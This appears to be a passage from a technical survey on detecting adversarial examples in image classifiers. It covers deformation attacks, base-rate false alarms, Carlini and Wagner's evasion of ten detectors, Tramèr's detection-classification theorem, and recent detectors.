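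The Fourier detector has a different weakness. If a picture is shifted by whole pixels and the content that leaves one side returns on the other, only the phases change, so a detector that uses only magnitudes can't detect the shift. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel weaken the finest waves, whereas noise usually strengthens them, so a detector trained on noise might rate a slightly warped picture as more normal than the original.

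### Few tests on moved content

Xiao and colleagues write that stAdv images are harder to detect with current defences. The defences in their experiments, adversarial training and blurring, are meant to produce the right label, not to flag tampering. Alaifari and colleagues also tested ADef against adversarial training, not against a detector. The five attacks in *SpectralDefense* and the four in Liu and colleagues' study all change pixel values. *AED-PADA* (2024), which examines how well detectors handle unfamiliar attacks, tests them on seven more pixel-level attacks. There is therefore little basis for estimating how often detectors would catch stAdv or ADef images.

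Aldahdooh and colleagues included one deformation, the shifts and rotations of Engstrom and colleagues. They report that LID detected it effectively, while NSS was effective only on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. A third detector, which combines the classifier's uncertainty with how typical the picture's activations are, did poorly. The researchers explain that their classifiers had seen moved pictures during training, so the classifiers gave wrong labels without becoming noticeably uncertain.

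These results suggest that activations can reveal some deformations even when pixel statistics look normal. But a 30-degree rotation differs greatly from a flow that moves content by less than a pixel, so LID's success on one may not carry over to the other.

### Why most alarms are false

Detector tests usually contain as many attacks as normal pictures. In practice, attacks may be rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 85% of attacks with 5% false alarms, roughly the rates that Xu and colleagues reported for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. Out of a million pictures:

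| | Pictures | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 850 |
| Normal | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,800 |

Only 850 of the 50,800 flagged pictures are attacks, or 1.7%. In general, if a share π of pictures are attacks, the detector catches a share d of them, and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Even with the best false-alarm rates above, most alarms would still be false. The enhanced SRM detector catches 98.1% of images with faint FGSM noise and wrongly flags 1.9% of normal ones, so about 5% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 85% of tampered images could wrongly flag only about 0.085% of normal ones, or one in 1,175.

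Such a detector may still be useful for choosing which pictures to send to a slower, more reliable check, because a flagged picture in the first example is about 17 times as likely to be an attack as a random one. Blocking every flagged picture would reject about 50,000 harmless ones to stop 850 attacks.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. For example, detectors that use a neural network to separate normal from attacked images caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to catch 70%.

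To evade such a detector on purpose, Carlini and Wagner treated "tampered" as one more label. If the classifier has N labels with logits Z, and the detector flags a picture when its score D is above zero, the combined scores are

$$G(x)_i = Z(x)_i \;\; (i \le N), \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1)\,\max_j Z(x)_j$$

As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra label has the highest score exactly when the detector would flag the picture. The attacker can then run the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack on G. If one of the usual wrong labels has the highest score, the picture has fooled both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST this attack always succeeded, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the distance grew by less than 5%.

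Another detector flagged pictures whose activations were unlike those of training pictures with the same label. On CIFAR-10 it failed even when the attacker made no special effort to evade it, because 80% of the attacked pictures appeared more typical than their originals.

The most resistant detector switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the answers vary. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini and Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% in a first attempt to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98% succeeded. This made the average change on CIFAR-10 about five times larger, with an L2 distance of 1.1, or about 5 brightness levels per value. They judged the changes imperceptible but did not test them with viewers. On MNIST, the distance of 3.68 was close to what people would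 notice.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known property separates adversarial pictures from normal ones in every case, and that detectors working directly on pixel values are too simple. Liu and colleagues' later results on large photographs weaken the second conclusion when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an informed attacker cannot apply the usual method to their detector because it isn't a neural network, and they leave open how else to attack it. Counting and rounding hide the gradient, but an attacker might train a neural network to imitate the detector and attack that instead. Harder and colleagues' simple detector doesn't hide its gradient, so an attacker can compute the gradient of its score directly. They too leave tests with informed attackers to later work.

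### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. The detector withstands an attack if it either flags the attacked picture or labels it correctly. It must also accept the original picture and label it correctly.

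The classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. Otherwise, it searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts and uses that picture's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original x to y, at most ε/2 away. The search will find something, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted picture z that the search finds satisfies

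$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z) \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector withstands all attacks of size up to ε, so z must have the right label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. If that were correct, by the theorem there would also be a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Either the detectors' developers had made a breakthrough without noticing it, or the attacks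 in their tests were too weak. Tramèr considers weak attacks the more likely explanation, though the theorem does not prove it.

One of these claims, which covered changes to MNIST digits of up to 8.9 in L2 distance, was impossible for a simpler reason. That limit is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a real image of an 8 and stay within it.

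Results for certified detectors, which come with a mathematical proof, fit the theorem closely. One detector's proof covered 37% of CIFAR-10 images for noise up to 8/255, and a certified classifier's proof covered 39% for noise up to half that level (4/255).

The theorem holds for any distance that is a metric, but the displacement budget of a deformation attack isn't quite one. A metric requires the distance from x to y to equal the distance from y to x. If a half-pixel shift blurs fine stripes into uniform grey, no further shift can restore them. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit detectors of stAdv or ADef, but this doesn't suggest that such detectors would be easy to build.

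### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Newer detectors mostly examine a model's behaviour or an image's meaning instead of pixel statistics. *Protego* (2025) presents a detector for vision transformers and tests it on three models with attacks including FGSM, BIM and PGD. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) argues for detection on the grounds that filtering out an attack does not identify the attacker or deter another attempt.

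Many of these studies still summarise their results by AUC, from which an operator cannot work out how many false alarms to expect. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) reports an AUC of 97.8% on CIFAR-10, ahead of seven other detectors. Harder and colleagues' detector had the same AUC for BIM and wrongly flagged about 7% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1.4% of that detector's alarms would be real. Two detectors with the same AUC can have different false-alarm rates, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

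*AEGIS* (2026) criticises detectors that check whether a picture's label changes under small alterations. It finds that most rely on a few measures of instability and don't use what the picture shows, so they can miss manipulations that fit its content. It also reports that detectors that use the picture's meaning cope better with attacks that preserve its structure, but often take a lot of computation, depend on the categories of a particular dataset, and work poorly across different kinds of attack.
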